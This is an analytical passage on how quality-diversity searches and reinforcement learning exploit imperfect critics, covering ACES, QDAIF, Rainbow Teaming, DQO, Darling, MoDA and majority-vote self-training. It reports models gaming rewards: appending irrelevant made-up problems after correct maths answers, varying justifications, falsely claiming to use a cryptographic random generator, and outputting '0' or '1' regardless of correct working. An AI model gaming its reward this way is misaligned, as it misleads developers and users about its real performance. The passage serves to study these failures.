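Pourcel and colleagues checked the labeller by tagging 60 puzzles by hand and comparing the results. In the 2024 version, 71% of the labels that the labeller assigned were correct (its precision), and it assigned 75% of the correct labels (its recall).

One puzzle from 2023, for example, asks for a palindrome and a number divisible by both 3 and 5, with "deed" and 30 as the sample solution. The labeller listed sorting and searching, counting and combinatorics, and string manipulation. By the paper's definitions, the puzzle seems to need string manipulation and basic mathematics. If so, one of the three labels is correct (a precision of 0.33), and the labeller found one of the two required skills (a recall of 0.5). The puzzle's text describes the task accurately, so this looks like an ordinary error.

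In ACES, a puzzle's cell depends on its whole combination of labels, so a label precision of 0.71 can still leave many puzzles in the wrong cell. If labels were wrong independently of each other, all the labels would be correct on only 36% of puzzles with three labels and 18% of puzzles with five. Real errors probably cluster on confusing puzzles, which would make these percentages higher.

Random errors can also inflate the number of filled cells. Suppose a collection has 100 puzzles that need only recursion. The labeller always labels recursion correctly but adds one random extra skill to 41 of the puzzles, so its precision is 100 out of 141, or 0.71. The puzzles belong in one cell, but on average they would fill about 18. The archive looks far more varied than it is, even though no generator has exploited anything.

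ACES filled up to 700 cells, about 3% of those possible and far more than the methods it was compared with. Given the labeller's error rate, some of these cells probably contain no puzzle that belongs there. Missed labels have the opposite effect and can put two different kinds of puzzle in the same cell. The true number of combinations could therefore be higher or lower than 700. The other methods' puzzles also went through an imperfect labeller, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the raw count. However, a method that gives its generator target skills has more opportunity to benefit from false labels.

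Pourcel and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that people also find it hard to label these puzzles, and that a search can produce variety without perfect labels. Both points are reasonable, but a sample of 60 puzzles covers at most 60 cells, fewer than a tenth of those filled, so it can't show which of the rare cells are genuine.

### Whether the puzzles really varied

The researchers therefore measured diversity again without the labels. They used embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar texts get similar lists. If ACES had produced the same few puzzles under hundreds of false labels, the puzzles' embeddings should have been close together.

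The 2023 version compared ACES with ELM, a search method that asks a language model to change existing puzzles, and measured diversity with three embedding models. ELM searched for puzzles to fill 1,024 regions of one model's embedding space, a number chosen to match the number of cells in the ACES archive. Its diversity was fairly high in that space, but it did worse in the other two, where ACES came first. A version of ELM that used skill labels but no target skills came first even in the space that the original ELM had optimised for.

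The 2024 version reports a similar contrast. A baseline that optimised diversity in one embedding space didn't gain diversity in others, while ACES did, although its search used none of them. This result is hard to explain if nearly all the variety in ACES came from false labels.

But the measurement isn't fully independent of the exploit. In 2023, the embedding models took each puzzle and its solution as input, and the puzzles usually contained a written explanation. A false comment about trees or geometry can change an embedding as well as a label. Longer or more elaborate code can also spread embeddings out, and ACES produced longer puzzles than a baseline that only imitated existing ones. Even a perfect embedding measure would only show that the collection varied as a whole, and it could rise while hundreds of puzzles were in the wrong cells.

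Training results also help measure whether the variety was useful, and they changed between the versions. In 2023, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each method's puzzles and tested it on a standard set. The simple imitation method gave the best results, though its puzzles were the least diverse, and collections that filled more cells tended to do worse. Pourcel and colleagues later reported that puzzles from the later system were better for training than other generated puzzles when the test was hard, and that this advantage grew with the test's difficulty. The later system also selected for difficulty, so the improvement can't be credited to the labels alone.

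The evidence makes wholesale label hacking unlikely in the published system, but a smaller amount is still possible. One sign would be false labels that match the target skills more often than chance. With three target skills out of 20, a random false label would match one of them about 15% of the time. A much higher rate would be suspicious but not conclusive, because a generator targeting recursion may produce puzzles that almost need it. To separate the two explanations, researchers could remove the comments, give the functions neutral names, write new descriptions and run the labeller again. If many of the false labels disappeared, the generator's wording had caused them.

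## Searching for stories and prompts with a model as the critic

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (QDAIF) applies the same kind of search as ACES to short stories, opinion pieces and poems, which can't be tested by running them as ACES's puzzles can. A judge supplies both the quality score and the label. The search could exploit either one, and the main way to find out is to have people read the results.

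### How QDAIF scores, files and breeds texts

In the story experiments, every text had to feature a suspicious spy and a rich politician. The judge, a 70-billion-parameter language model, answered whether the text was a high-quality short story about these two characters. Its instructions mentioned good flow and an interesting plot, and warned against repetition, titles and web addresses. QDAIF converts the probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a score from 0 to 1, so a story that gets 90% "yes" and 10% "no" scores 0.9.

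The judge's answer to a second question determines where the story goes in the archive. For endings, the judge chooses between "happy ending" and "tragedy", and the probabilities again give a number from 0 to 1. The archive divides this range into 20 cells of unequal width. One of the middle cells covers 0.5 to 0.8, while the last covers only 0.995 to 1. The researchers made the outer cells narrow because the judge's probabilities didn't change evenly with how the texts read. Cells of equal width left the middle of the archive empty in the search for opinion pieces, but worked better than unequal ones in the search for horror and romance stories. How varied a collection looks therefore depends partly on how its designers divide the judge's probabilities.

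To create a new story, the system puts three existing ones into a prompt, each introduced as a random example of a story about a spy and a politician. The generator, a smaller model with 13 billion parameters, continues the pattern by writing a fourth. The new story then competes for its cell, as in any MAP-Elites search. A standard run repeats this 2,000 times.

As in ACES, the examples come from the archive, so a phrase that raises the score can spread from text to text. One method the researchers compared with QDAIF kept only the 100 highest-scoring texts and drew its examples from them. When it generated opinions about eating vegetables, almost all the new texts near the end of the run began with "I don't like".

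### What human readers thought

Six people rated five texts from each method in each of three domains: opinions on vegetables, stories that ranged from horror to romance, and stories that ranged from tragic to happy. They did not know which method had produced which text. Each text had two raters, who gave it one to five points for flow, plot, repetition and relevance, and put it in a category, such as happy ending, tragic ending or neither.

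The researchers combined these judgements into a human quality-diversity score. It adds up the average ratings for whichever of the three categories a reader found in a set, then divides by 15, the highest possible total. If a reader finds only two of the categories, the set can't score above 0.67, however good the texts are.

The strongest competitor involved no search. It gave the generator the same three hand-written examples every time.

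| Domain | Human quality-diversity, fixed examples | Human quality-diversity, QDAIF | Mean quality, fixed examples | Mean quality, QDAIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 1.000 | 0.617 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Stories by genre | 0.650 | 0.767 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Stories by ending | 0.650 | 0.933 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Average | 0.767 | 0.772 | 4.13 | 3.90 |

The average quality-diversity scores are nearly tied, at 0.767 and 0.772, and the fixed examples are ahead on quality alone. If one reader had given one more point to a text that was the only one in its category, that method's average would have risen by about 0.011, about twice the gap between the two averages.

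The ratings differed by domain. Readers preferred QDAIF's stories on both measures, but they gave the fixed-example opinions full marks and QDAIF's opinions only 3.2. The judge's totals were clearly higher for QDAIF in all three domains, so the judge and the readers disagreed about which method was better for opinions.

Part of the reason may be how the judge's question was worded. For opinions, the judge only had to determine whether the text was about someone liking or disliking vegetables, with reasons. The instructions didn't mention good writing or repetition. One opinion that scored 0.99 is on topic but does little except repeat that its writer likes and doesn't like vegetables. This still counts as exploitation, but a better-worded question might fix it without a better judge.

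The fixed examples also had an advantage unrelated to the judge. The generator closely imitated these hand-written texts and sometimes copied them outright, so readers were partly rating the researchers' own writing.

### Why the top of the scale matters most

Across most of the scale, texts with higher scores from the judge also got higher ratings from people. For scores between 0.995 and 1, the relationship disappeared. The researchers suspected reward hacking, in which the generator produced features or phrases that raised the judge's scores but not the readers' ratings.

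Exploitation should show up first in searches that use a model as the critic, because selection favours texts that the model overrates, and the longer a search runs, the more of its archive consists of texts with the highest scores.

The yes-or-no question adds another problem, because the score measures certainty that a story is good, not how good it is. At a score of 0.9, "yes" is nine times as probable as "no". At 0.995 the ratio is 199, and at 0.999 it is 999. A competent, unremarkable story about a spy and a politician might well deserve a firm "yes", and a third mention of the politician's wealth, rather than a better plot, could raise its score from 0.995 to 0.999. The search still treats this as an improvement and replaces the earlier story with the new one.

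The breakdown alone doesn't prove exploitation, because a judge that could no longer usefully distinguish between the texts would produce the same pattern. Two readers of the same text also differed by 0.9 points on average, enough to hide small differences among texts that are all fairly good.

Runs that started without the hand-written examples give stronger evidence that the search can reach high scores with texts that people think are bad. The judge gave these runs totals similar to those of the standard runs, although the totals varied more in the genre domain. Human readers rated the texts far lower than those from the standard runs, with a mean quality of 2.23 against 3.90 and a quality-diversity score of 0.383 against 0.772. Some opinion pieces kept repeating words from the generator's prompt, such as "Here is a random opinion piece". Some stories had stray titles, which the judge's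 instructions listed as undesirable.

The generator's size had a similar effect. The judge's total for stories by genre was lower with a 70-billion-parameter generator than with a 13-billion-parameter one, but human quality ratings rose from 3.43 to 4.03. Choosing by the judge's total alone would therefore have meant picking the generator whose stories people rated lower.

The human study covered only one run per method in each domain and five texts per run, which is too few to settle how common any of this is. The readers were co-authors of the paper and selected colleagues. They weren't told which method produced each text, but those who had worked on the project may have recognised a method's style, or names and phrases from the hand-written examples. Outside readers might also have had different standards for a good story. These limitations cast more doubt on the close comparison between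 QDAIF and the fixed examples than on the 1.7-point gap between runs with and without hand-written examples.

### When the critic measures similarity

The researchers also tried a different critic for the opinion pieces, which scored quality as the similarity between a text's embedding and that of the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". They ran four versions of the search with each critic. In all four, readers preferred the texts found with the prompted judge, giving them mean ratings from 1.7 to 4.3, compared with 1.3 to 2.3 for those found with the similarity score.

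The results clearly show the exploit. The text "Random opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods" scored 0.923 for similarity, but both readers gave it the lowest possible rating. A short sentence calling such foods fantastic scored 0.738, and the readers gave it four out of five on average.

A more accurate embedding model wouldn't solve this, because the text most similar to a phrase is the phrase itself, and this phrase describes an opinion without expressing one. The designers hoped that texts near the reference would be good opinions. That is roughly true of ordinary writing, but a search that keeps getting closer to the reference ends up with text unlike ordinary writing, for which the assumption no longer holds.

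The German company Aleph Alpha had reported the same thing in May 2023, in a blog post also called *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*. Some of its researchers worked on QDAIF. The task was to write reviews of *Die Hard*, and the reference was "Movie review for the film 'Die Hard'". After 500 rounds, one cell contained the text "This is review for the movie Die Hard."

That cell was near the positive end of the archive, though the sentence expresses no view of the film. A prompted language model had supplied the label, so the text had a quality score and a sentiment label that it didn't deserve, and it still added to the total that the post used to compare methods. On a larger grid of 400 cells, this total was 136 for QDAIF and 42 for the method without a search. The search was good at raising the score, but the total doesn't measure how many cells held real reviews.

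These comparisons support using a prompted judge rather than similarity to a phrase, at least for opinions. They don't show that a prompted judge is safe, because the lowest of its four ratings, 1.7, came from a run that filled up with phrases from the generator's own prompt.

### Labels that miss what a writer wants

QDAIF's labels agreed fairly well with human readers' labels. The judge chose the same category as a human reader 73% of the time, as often as two readers agreed with each other. When both readers chose the same category and it wasn't the neutral one, the judge agreed with them 95% of the time.

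But a correct label can still leave out something important. In one experiment, the archive arranged stories on a scale from the spy as hero to the politician as hero. The search filled all 20 cells and scored 19.6 out of 20. Many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted, and some left out the other character. One story at the politician's end describes a scheme to win a rival's trust and has no spy in it. The judge gave it 0.81 for quality, even though the quality question asked for both characters.

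That story's label is correct, unlike the false skill labels in ACES. Focusing on one character is an easy way to make the hero unmistakable, and the outermost cells accept only texts that the judge labels with near certainty. The archive rewarded clear heroes but not a scene between the spy and the politician. The researchers ran this experiment only once, so the neglect could be partly due to chance.

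The score of 19.6 was also the highest among the five alternative ways of arranging stories that they tested. The lowest, 12.7, came from a search for poetic and formal stories, in which many of the poetic cells stayed empty. Anyone looking at that archive would notice the problem, but they would have no reason to look further into a full archive that scored 19.6.

Labels can also be wrong. In the poetry experiments, GPT-4 wrote the poems, rated them from 1 to 10 and sorted them by form and tone. It gave 7 out of 10 to a three-line poem that it had labelled a romantic sonnet, although a sonnet has 14 lines. Its repeated ratings of the same poem varied by at most one point, but consistent judgements can still be wrong.

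Judges' labels can also miss variety. In another test, GPT-4 wrote solutions to a sorting problem and labelled them by readability and efficiency. QDAIF and a method without a search each filled six of the nine cells, but when the researchers counted the sorting algorithms used, 53 of QDAIF's 100 programs used something other than bubble sort, a simple and common algorithm, compared with 5 of the other method's 100. Nearly the same number passed the problem's tests, 77 and 78.

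### An earlier case with images

The MAP-Elites algorithm had produced an exploit years before anyone used it with language models. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used it to evolve images against a classifier, a model that names the object in a picture. Their archive had a cell for each of 1,000 kinds of object, and the score was the classifier's confidence that the image showed that object. They had hoped for recognisable pictures, but the classifier gave confidence scores of at least 99.99% to many images that people couldn't recognise.

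The "starfish" image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. A classifier learns to tell its categories apart, so a few distinguishing features can be enough for a high score, and the rest of the animal adds little. On a website where people chose which images to breed from, the same drawing method had produced pictures that both people and the classifier could recognise, so the method wasn't the problem.

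QDAIF cites this work when discussing suspected reward hacking in its own results. It suggests using several different judges together, although Nguyen and colleagues found that images could also fool the average of three classifiers.

### Scoring one text or comparing two

Rainbow Teaming, a later system, uses MAP-Elites to collect prompts that make a chatbot give unsafe answers, so that developers can find its weaknesses. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of its researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the first version scored each prompt by the probability a classifier gave that the chatbot's answer was unsafe. The search found prompts that worked, but it also found very unusual ones that led the classifier to mark safe answers as unsafe. Those prompts came to dominate the archive, and developers who relied on it would have tried to fix weaknesses that the chatbot didn't have.

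The team replaced the classifier with a judge that compares answers, and Samvelyan reported that this judge was more resistant to the problem.

There are good reasons to expect this. When two stories both get a near-certain "yes", their scores hardly differ, but a judge can still pick the one with the better plot. A comparison also gives the judge a reference point for an odd text. A strange but harmless answer may look suspicious alone, but much less so beside a really dangerous one.

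Storing scores also preserves the critic's random errors. If a bad story gets 0.999 by chance, it keeps its cell until another story scores higher. In a search based on comparisons, it has to win again each time a new story competes for the cell. If it beats better stories only 30% of the time, its chance of beating five in a row is about 0.2%.

The same arithmetic can also eliminate good stories. A story that wins 90% of its comparisons with worse stories has a 12% chance of surviving 20 of them. A standard QDAIF run produces 2,000 texts for 20 cells, or 100 per cell on average, so a comparison-based version would probably have to repeat each comparison several times to avoid losing the best stories.

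Comparing texts doesn't remove a judge's consistent preference. A judge that favors padding will probably choose the padded text, as two of the three judges did in the padding test by Zheng and colleagues. The order of the texts can also change the verdict, which can't happen when a judge scores one text at a time.

The direct evidence that comparing texts is safer than scoring them in this kind of search is Samvelyan's account, which gives no figures. The team may also have changed the model when it changed the method, and a better model could explain the improvement. A fair test would run two searches with the same judge model and computing budget, one scoring texts and the other comparing them. Readers who didn't know which search a text came from would then rate the results. Until then, comparing is a reasonable choice for quality, especially near the top of the scale, but its advantage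 is unproven.

It would do little about wrong labels in any case. A new text that lands in an empty cell isn't compared with anything, so the three-line sonnet would still have entered the archive.

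## Rewarding a model for varied answers

Reinforcement learning usually has no archive to preserve varied answers, and a generator rewarded only for quality tends to repeat a few answers. Many developers therefore also reward answers that differ from each other, but this gives the generator another score to exploit.

### Why training for quality narrows the answers

In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) asked a model 100 times to recommend a city to visit. After GRPO training for quality alone, it named Tokyo 97 times and New York three times.

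When a reward scores each answer separately, a good recommendation such as Tokyo earns as much the 97th time as the first. *DiverseGRPO* (2025), a study of image generators, shows that under such a reward the model ends up producing only the kind of output with the highest average score. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) describes a rich-get-richer loop in which common answers are reinforced more often, even if rarer answers score about the same.

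A penalty on KL divergence slows the narrowing. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) uses a standard result, by which the best policy under such a penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to:

original probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher. The higher-scoring answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other if β is 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely if β is 0.01. When β is small, a judge's slight preference, right or wrong, can therefore determine almost every answer the model gives.

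### How difference becomes a score

Word overlap takes the least compute to measure, for example as the share of an answer's four-word sequences that no other answer in the group contains. A paraphrase of another answer scores well on this measure even though it adds no new content.

Embeddings come closer to measuring meaning, but the result depends on how the system combines the distances between them. Cosine distance is 0 for embeddings that point the same way, 1 for unrelated ones and 2 for opposites. Four unrelated answers have an average distance of 1. Two pairs of identical answers, with one pair opposite to the other, have an average of 1.33, so the more repetitive set scores higher. In the city test, a model trained on average distance named New Orleans 48 times and Asheville 37 times.

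Chen and colleagues' method, DQO, avoids this by using the determinant of a table of similarities. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. For a larger group, it measures the volume that the embeddings span, and a single identical pair makes it zero. This version named 11 cities, and Budapest was the most common at 45.

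A trained classifier can instead decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Gains in diversity may not last, whichever measure is used. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) rewarded models in conversation for writing messages that differed from their own earlier ones and from each other's. Measured diversity rose substantially, but the reward wasn't enough to sustain the increase.

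### Correct answers followed by filler

DQO adds the quality scores of a group of answers to a weighted logarithm of the determinant. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the quality score at first depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The model learned to give the correct answer and then add irrelevant text.

In one problem, the model had to work out how many coins Gretchen had. It correctly answered 110, then made up an unrelated multiple-choice question about sums of powers of five and started solving it. Correct solutions to an easy problem tend to resemble each other, so they offer little real variety. But the quality score can't fall after the model gives its final answer, and adding different filler to each response makes the group look diverse.

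The check correctly accepted 110 without relying on a judge's opinion, but it didn't cover the rest of the response. The exploit doesn't reduce accuracy, so a developer who tracked only accuracy and diversity would think the training had gone well.

Chen and colleagues then multiplied the diversity term by the similarity between the response and the prompt. The model began producing filler that looked more relevant. In one response, it correctly worked out that Bobby's lunches and breaks came to five hours, then made up a problem about walking his dog. If such filler raises diversity from 0.2 to 0.6 while similarity to the prompt stays at 0.8, the product still triples.

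The filler disappeared when a reward model scored the whole response. Text about Bobby's dog still adds diversity, but it now lowers the reward model's score. However, this replaces an exact check with a learned model, which may score long answers or fluent solutions with wrong results too highly. Chen and colleagues also list the need for a reward model as a limitation, since much reasoning work relies on checking final answers.

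The protection also depends on how much weight diversity gets. On an instruction-following task, changing DQO's settings to favour diversity raised the share of unique four-word sequences from 0.69 to 0.96 but cut the quality score from 6.56 to 3.44, even though the reward model was in place throughout. With the standard settings, DQO nearly matched GRPO on GSM8K with one attempt (76.3 against 76.8) and beat it with the best of ten (91.2 against 87.9).

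People compared the diversity of DQO's answers with the baseline's on only 18 prompts. Their ratings averaged 0.66 on a scale from 0 (the baseline's answers were clearly more diverse) to 1 (DQO's were), and GPT-4o-mini's averaged 0.67. The researchers call the two sets of ratings highly correlated, but the correlation across the 18 prompts is only about 0.4. Raters were asked just which answers were more diverse, so the ratings don't show whether the extra variety was useful.

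*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) uses a simpler defence. It gives a diversity bonus only for correct answers and caps the bonus's size. Requiring a correct answer wouldn't have stopped the filler about powers of five, which followed a correct answer, but the cap would have limited the bonus it received.

### Multiplying quality by difference

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduced a method called Darling. For each answer in a group, a classifier counts how many of the others have a different meaning. The reward is:

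reward = quality × (number of different answers ÷ number of other answers)

The second factor is rescaled to between 0 and 1 where necessary. In their example, a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three, so its factor is 2/3. The other two jokes each have a factor of 1. A "bug" joke with a quality of 0.9 would therefore get a reward of 0.6, less than one of the other two jokes would get with a quality of 0.7.

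Darling also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a step that can turn tiny differences in score into large ones. The table shows results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The win rates are based on GPT-4o's judgments, and a classifier counted the distinct answers on NoveltyBench, a test of variety.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard creative writing win rate | Distinct answers |
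|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without the division | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 54.4% | 4.34 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 45.6% | 59.5% | 3.53 |
| Quality × unique four-word sequences | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 |
| Darling | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

DivPO trains the model on pairs of answers, so that it learns to prefer the most unusual good answer over the most ordinary bad one. GRPO-Unlikeliness gives a higher reward to answers that the model rarely produces.

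Dropping the division accounts for much of Darling's advantage in quality over GRPO, and by itself raises the creative writing win rate from 61.1% to 68.1%. But the gain in variety depends on the diversity reward. Adding the two scores instead of multiplying them gave similar results (53.2%, 69.2% and 5.23).

In competition maths, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with Darling averaged 26.9% accuracy on one attempt, compared with 23.4% when trained with GRPO. The chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts was 61.0% with Darling and 53.4% with GRPO. These are the strongest results for Darling, because a program checked the answers and adding filler can't make a wrong answer correct.

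The word-overlap version produced the same kind of filler as DQO did. After giving a final answer of 8, the model discussed which parts had been difficult, what it had learned and how hard the problem was. Multiplication doesn't prevent this, because a correct answer keeps its full quality score whatever follows it. Single-attempt accuracy fell slightly, to 22.5%.

Darling's classifier is harder to fool with rewording, but it agreed with human labels only 78% of the time. Suppose a model writes eight equivalent answers and the classifier wrongly treats one as different from the rest. That answer's reward is multiplied by 1 and the others' rewards by 1/7, so a single mistake gives it a sevenfold advantage. This resembles label hacking in ACES, but here the false label directly changes the generator. The classifier's training labels also came from NoveltyBench, so the benchmark may miss some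 of the classifier's mistakes. For maths, another model supplied the labels.

Some of the published examples look suspicious. When a user asked for one place to buy a wallet, without reasoning, the original model answered "Amazon" all four times. The Darling model named three different shops across four answers, each with a long justification. Li and colleagues count the two answers that recommend the same shop as meaningfully distinct because their reasons differ. Asked to pick a number, the model wrote in three of four answers that it had used a cryptographically strong random number generator, which it almost certainly hadn't. A few examples can't show that training caused this, but varying the justifications is an easy way to make similar answers look different. Only models scored these open-ended answers, so nobody knows whether people would have valued the variety.

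### Paying for diversity only above a quality threshold

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method called MoDA, which gives an answer no credit for diversity unless it is good enough. The model writes six answers to each request, each under an instruction such as "You are role 3". Users who want one ordinary answer leave the role out. The reward is:

reward = quality reward + 100 × gate × distance − penalties

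The distance runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far an answer's embedding is from the nearest of the other five, so one odd answer can't make the whole group look varied. The gate is 1 if a reward model's score for the answer reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The penalties are for excessive length, the wrong language and formatting faults.

To set the threshold, the original model answers each request five times before training starts:

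threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

If the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3.5. An answer can therefore qualify even if it scores below the original model's average of 5. Above the threshold, the quality reward soon levels off, while an extra 0.05 of distance adds five points. The gate mostly protects against bad answers and rewards an excellent answer little more than an adequate one.

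The ablations remove or replace parts of the method to show what the gate contributes. Accuracy is the average over seven standard benchmarks, and diversity is the average embedding distance between answers to open-ended prompts.

| Version | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles in the prompt, no training | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
| Quality reward only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
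| Diversity reward only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Quality + 1 × diversity | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Quality + 10 × diversity | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| MoDA with a single role | 69.0% | 69.9% | 0.239 |
| Full MoDA | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

Choosing by diversity alone would mean picking the model with 10.7% accuracy. Simple addition works at a weight of 1 and fails badly at 10, whereas MoDA uses a weight of 100 without collapsing. The separate roles add little diversity, so most of the gain seems to come from the reward.

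In the main comparison, MoDA reached a diversity of 0.482 and an accuracy of 73.2%, while Darling, trained on the same data, reached 0.203 and 57.9%. But the diversity score measures embedding distance, which MoDA's training rewards. MoDA raised that score from the original model's 0.132 to 0.482. The gain was proportionally much smaller, from 0.400 to 0.472, when a separately trained classifier judged whether answers differed.

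Some exploitation continued. When training started from GLM-4-9B, the model mixed languages so badly that the researchers had to increase the language penalty sharply. The model also added preambles such as "As a model...", because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. Its quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.14 to about 2.7, and removing the preambles raised it only to 3.3. The gate depends on the reward model, so a response that exploits the reward model can also pass the gate.

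Wrong answers can also get through. When the model was asked for a random reply to a chess opening by White, one of its six published answers was another move for White instead of a move for Black. The evaluation used benchmarks and AI judges, not human ratings of the variety. People might well like getting 40 shades of blue in 100 answers, up from 18 with the original model, but they might not want an invalid chess reply.

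### Lost variety as a sign of exploitation

Exploiting a quality reward can reduce diversity. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator to produce legible text. Its legibility score rose from 0.58 to 0.93, but the images became noisy, with blurred backgrounds. Diversity fell from 21.84 to 18.15, and the score from a human-preference model not used in training fell from 9.70 to 8.11. When they rewarded the generator for following complex prompts instead, diversity fell to 15.6 and the preference score to 6.73.

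A generator can earn more reward by repeating a trick that the reward overrates. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which image models lost diversity and produced visual patterns specific to the reward. In text, *RebuttalAgent* (2026) treats repetitive, templated replies to academic reviewers as a sign of reward hacking. To discourage them, it gives a bonus to replies that differ from a fixed set of generic ones.

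A fall in diversity is a reason to inspect the outputs, but it doesn't prove exploitation, since a model can settle on Tokyo without exploiting the feedback. Stable or rising diversity doesn't rule out exploitation either, because the filler in DQO raised diversity.

Restoring variety also doesn't necessarily restore quality. He and colleagues strengthened the training signal for good images that were unlike the others in their group, and did not change the signal for bad images. On the complex prompts, this raised diversity from 19.98 to 24.95, above the original model's 21.84. The preference score rose from 8.61 to 9.27, but stayed below the original model's 9.70.

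## Models that label or grade their own work

Unlike diversity rewards, majority-vote training encourages a model to give the same answer each time. Developers use it when they have questions but no answer key. The model answers each question many times, and the training system treats the most common answer as correct. This answer is called a pseudo-label because it comes from a model and nobody has checked it. Since the model being trained also supplies the labels, the errors it tends to make also tend to be marked correct.

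### How a majority becomes a certainty

Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer to a question 40% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time and some other answer 30% of the time. In a typical sample of ten attempts, four give that wrong answer, three give the right one and three give some other answer. The wrong answer wins the vote, so its four attempts get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. The average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so GRPO gives each of the four wrong attempts a value of about +1.22 and each of the other six, including the three correct ones, about −0.82.

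Training makes the wrong answer more common, which makes it more likely to win the next vote. In a simplified model with one adjustable number per answer, three policy-gradient updates with a step size of 1 raise its probability from 40% to 49%, 58% and then 67%. The rise stops when all the attempts agree, because they then earn the same reward and none scores above the average. Early on, the right answer can occasionally win a vote by chance and reverse the trend. With 32 attempts, it would win the first vote a little under one time in five.

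The updates reinforce the most common answer whether or not it is right, so if the answer at 40% had been correct, they would have made the model reliably correct. Suppose the right answer leads at 40% on half of a test's questions and trails at 30% on the rest. Accuracy then starts at 35% and ends at 50%, the share of questions on which the vote was right at the start. Majority-vote training can therefore help a model whose votes are more reliable than its single attempts.

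Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state the general result as a proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. When the reward is agreement with the vote, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, which leads to reward hacking if that answer is wrong. Their objective includes a KL divergence penalty, which would keep the probability slightly below 1. By the formula given earlier for such penalties, an answer that starts at 40% would end at about 99.99% with a penalty strength of 0.1.

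The proposition treats each question separately, so it does not cover the worst failure. If training on one question did not affect the others, accuracy would settle at the vote's starting accuracy, as in the example that ended at 50%. But the same weights answer every question, so the model can learn to write "0" for all of them. It then always agrees with itself and earns the full reward on every question without solving any.

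### Early gains, then one answer for everything

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. At each step, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each. The researchers trained it separately on three datasets: 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 from past papers of the American competition AIME, and 17,398 harder problems from DAPO. They measured accuracy on competition problems outside the training data.

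The model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training, whichever set it trained on. With MATH and AIME, it matched the peak accuracy of a model trained on the true answers. With DAPO, it reached about 75% of the final accuracy achieved by training on the true answers.

Accuracy in the DAPO run peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer 1, a response that earned the reward on any problem. At 16 problems per step, the model had seen roughly 6,400 to 9,600 problems when accuracy peaked, which is less than one pass through the set. It was still being given new problems when accuracy began to fall, so it can't have memorised their labels.

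The reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped as accuracy fell. Shafayat and colleagues could find the right time to stop using a small set of problems, 1% of DAPO, but they needed the correct answers to those problems.

Training on MATH for more than two passes also led to a collapse. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, stayed stable on MATH, had mixed results on AIME and collapsed on DAPO.

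Shafayat and colleagues suspected that training on harder problems makes models collapse earlier, because giving up on the mathematics is easier than learning it. This is plausible because switching to a constant answer raises the reward more on hard problems. The switch adds 0.7 if attempts at a hard problem agree 30% of the time, but only 0.1 if attempts at an easy problem already agree 90% of the time.

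The researchers then trained only on the easiest third of DAPO. The model did not collapse in three passes, and it reached about the same accuracy as training on the full set with true answers. This worked whether they chose the easy problems by the original model's accuracy or by how often its attempts agreed, and the second method needs no answer key. The reward soon settled at around 0.9, which left little to gain from a shortcut. They warn that collapse could still happen with more training.

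### Correct working, wrong answer

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tried majority voting on several small models from the Qwen and Llama families, using 1,024 training questions. Only a mathematics-specialised model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, improved without collapsing. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B initially improved on science questions but collapsed after about 500 steps.

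Two responses from step 846 show that the model had learned to give 0 as its final answer even when its reasoning was correct. One question asked how to prepare a sugar solution, and the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose. The other asked for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a constant torque against friction, and the model derived the correct formula. All its attempts at each question agreed on 0, so both responses earned the full reward.

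*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from mathematics. A model trained by majority vote was asked to simplify a fraction and add its numerator and denominator. It correctly reached 109/33 and a sum of 142, but then gave 0 as its answer.

In these examples, the model could still solve the problem. The vote compares only final answers, so the model could keep its reasoning and change only the last line. Someone who read the reasoning without checking the answer could easily miss that the answer was wrong. An automatic test of final answers would score the model as if it had completely lost the ability to solve such problems.

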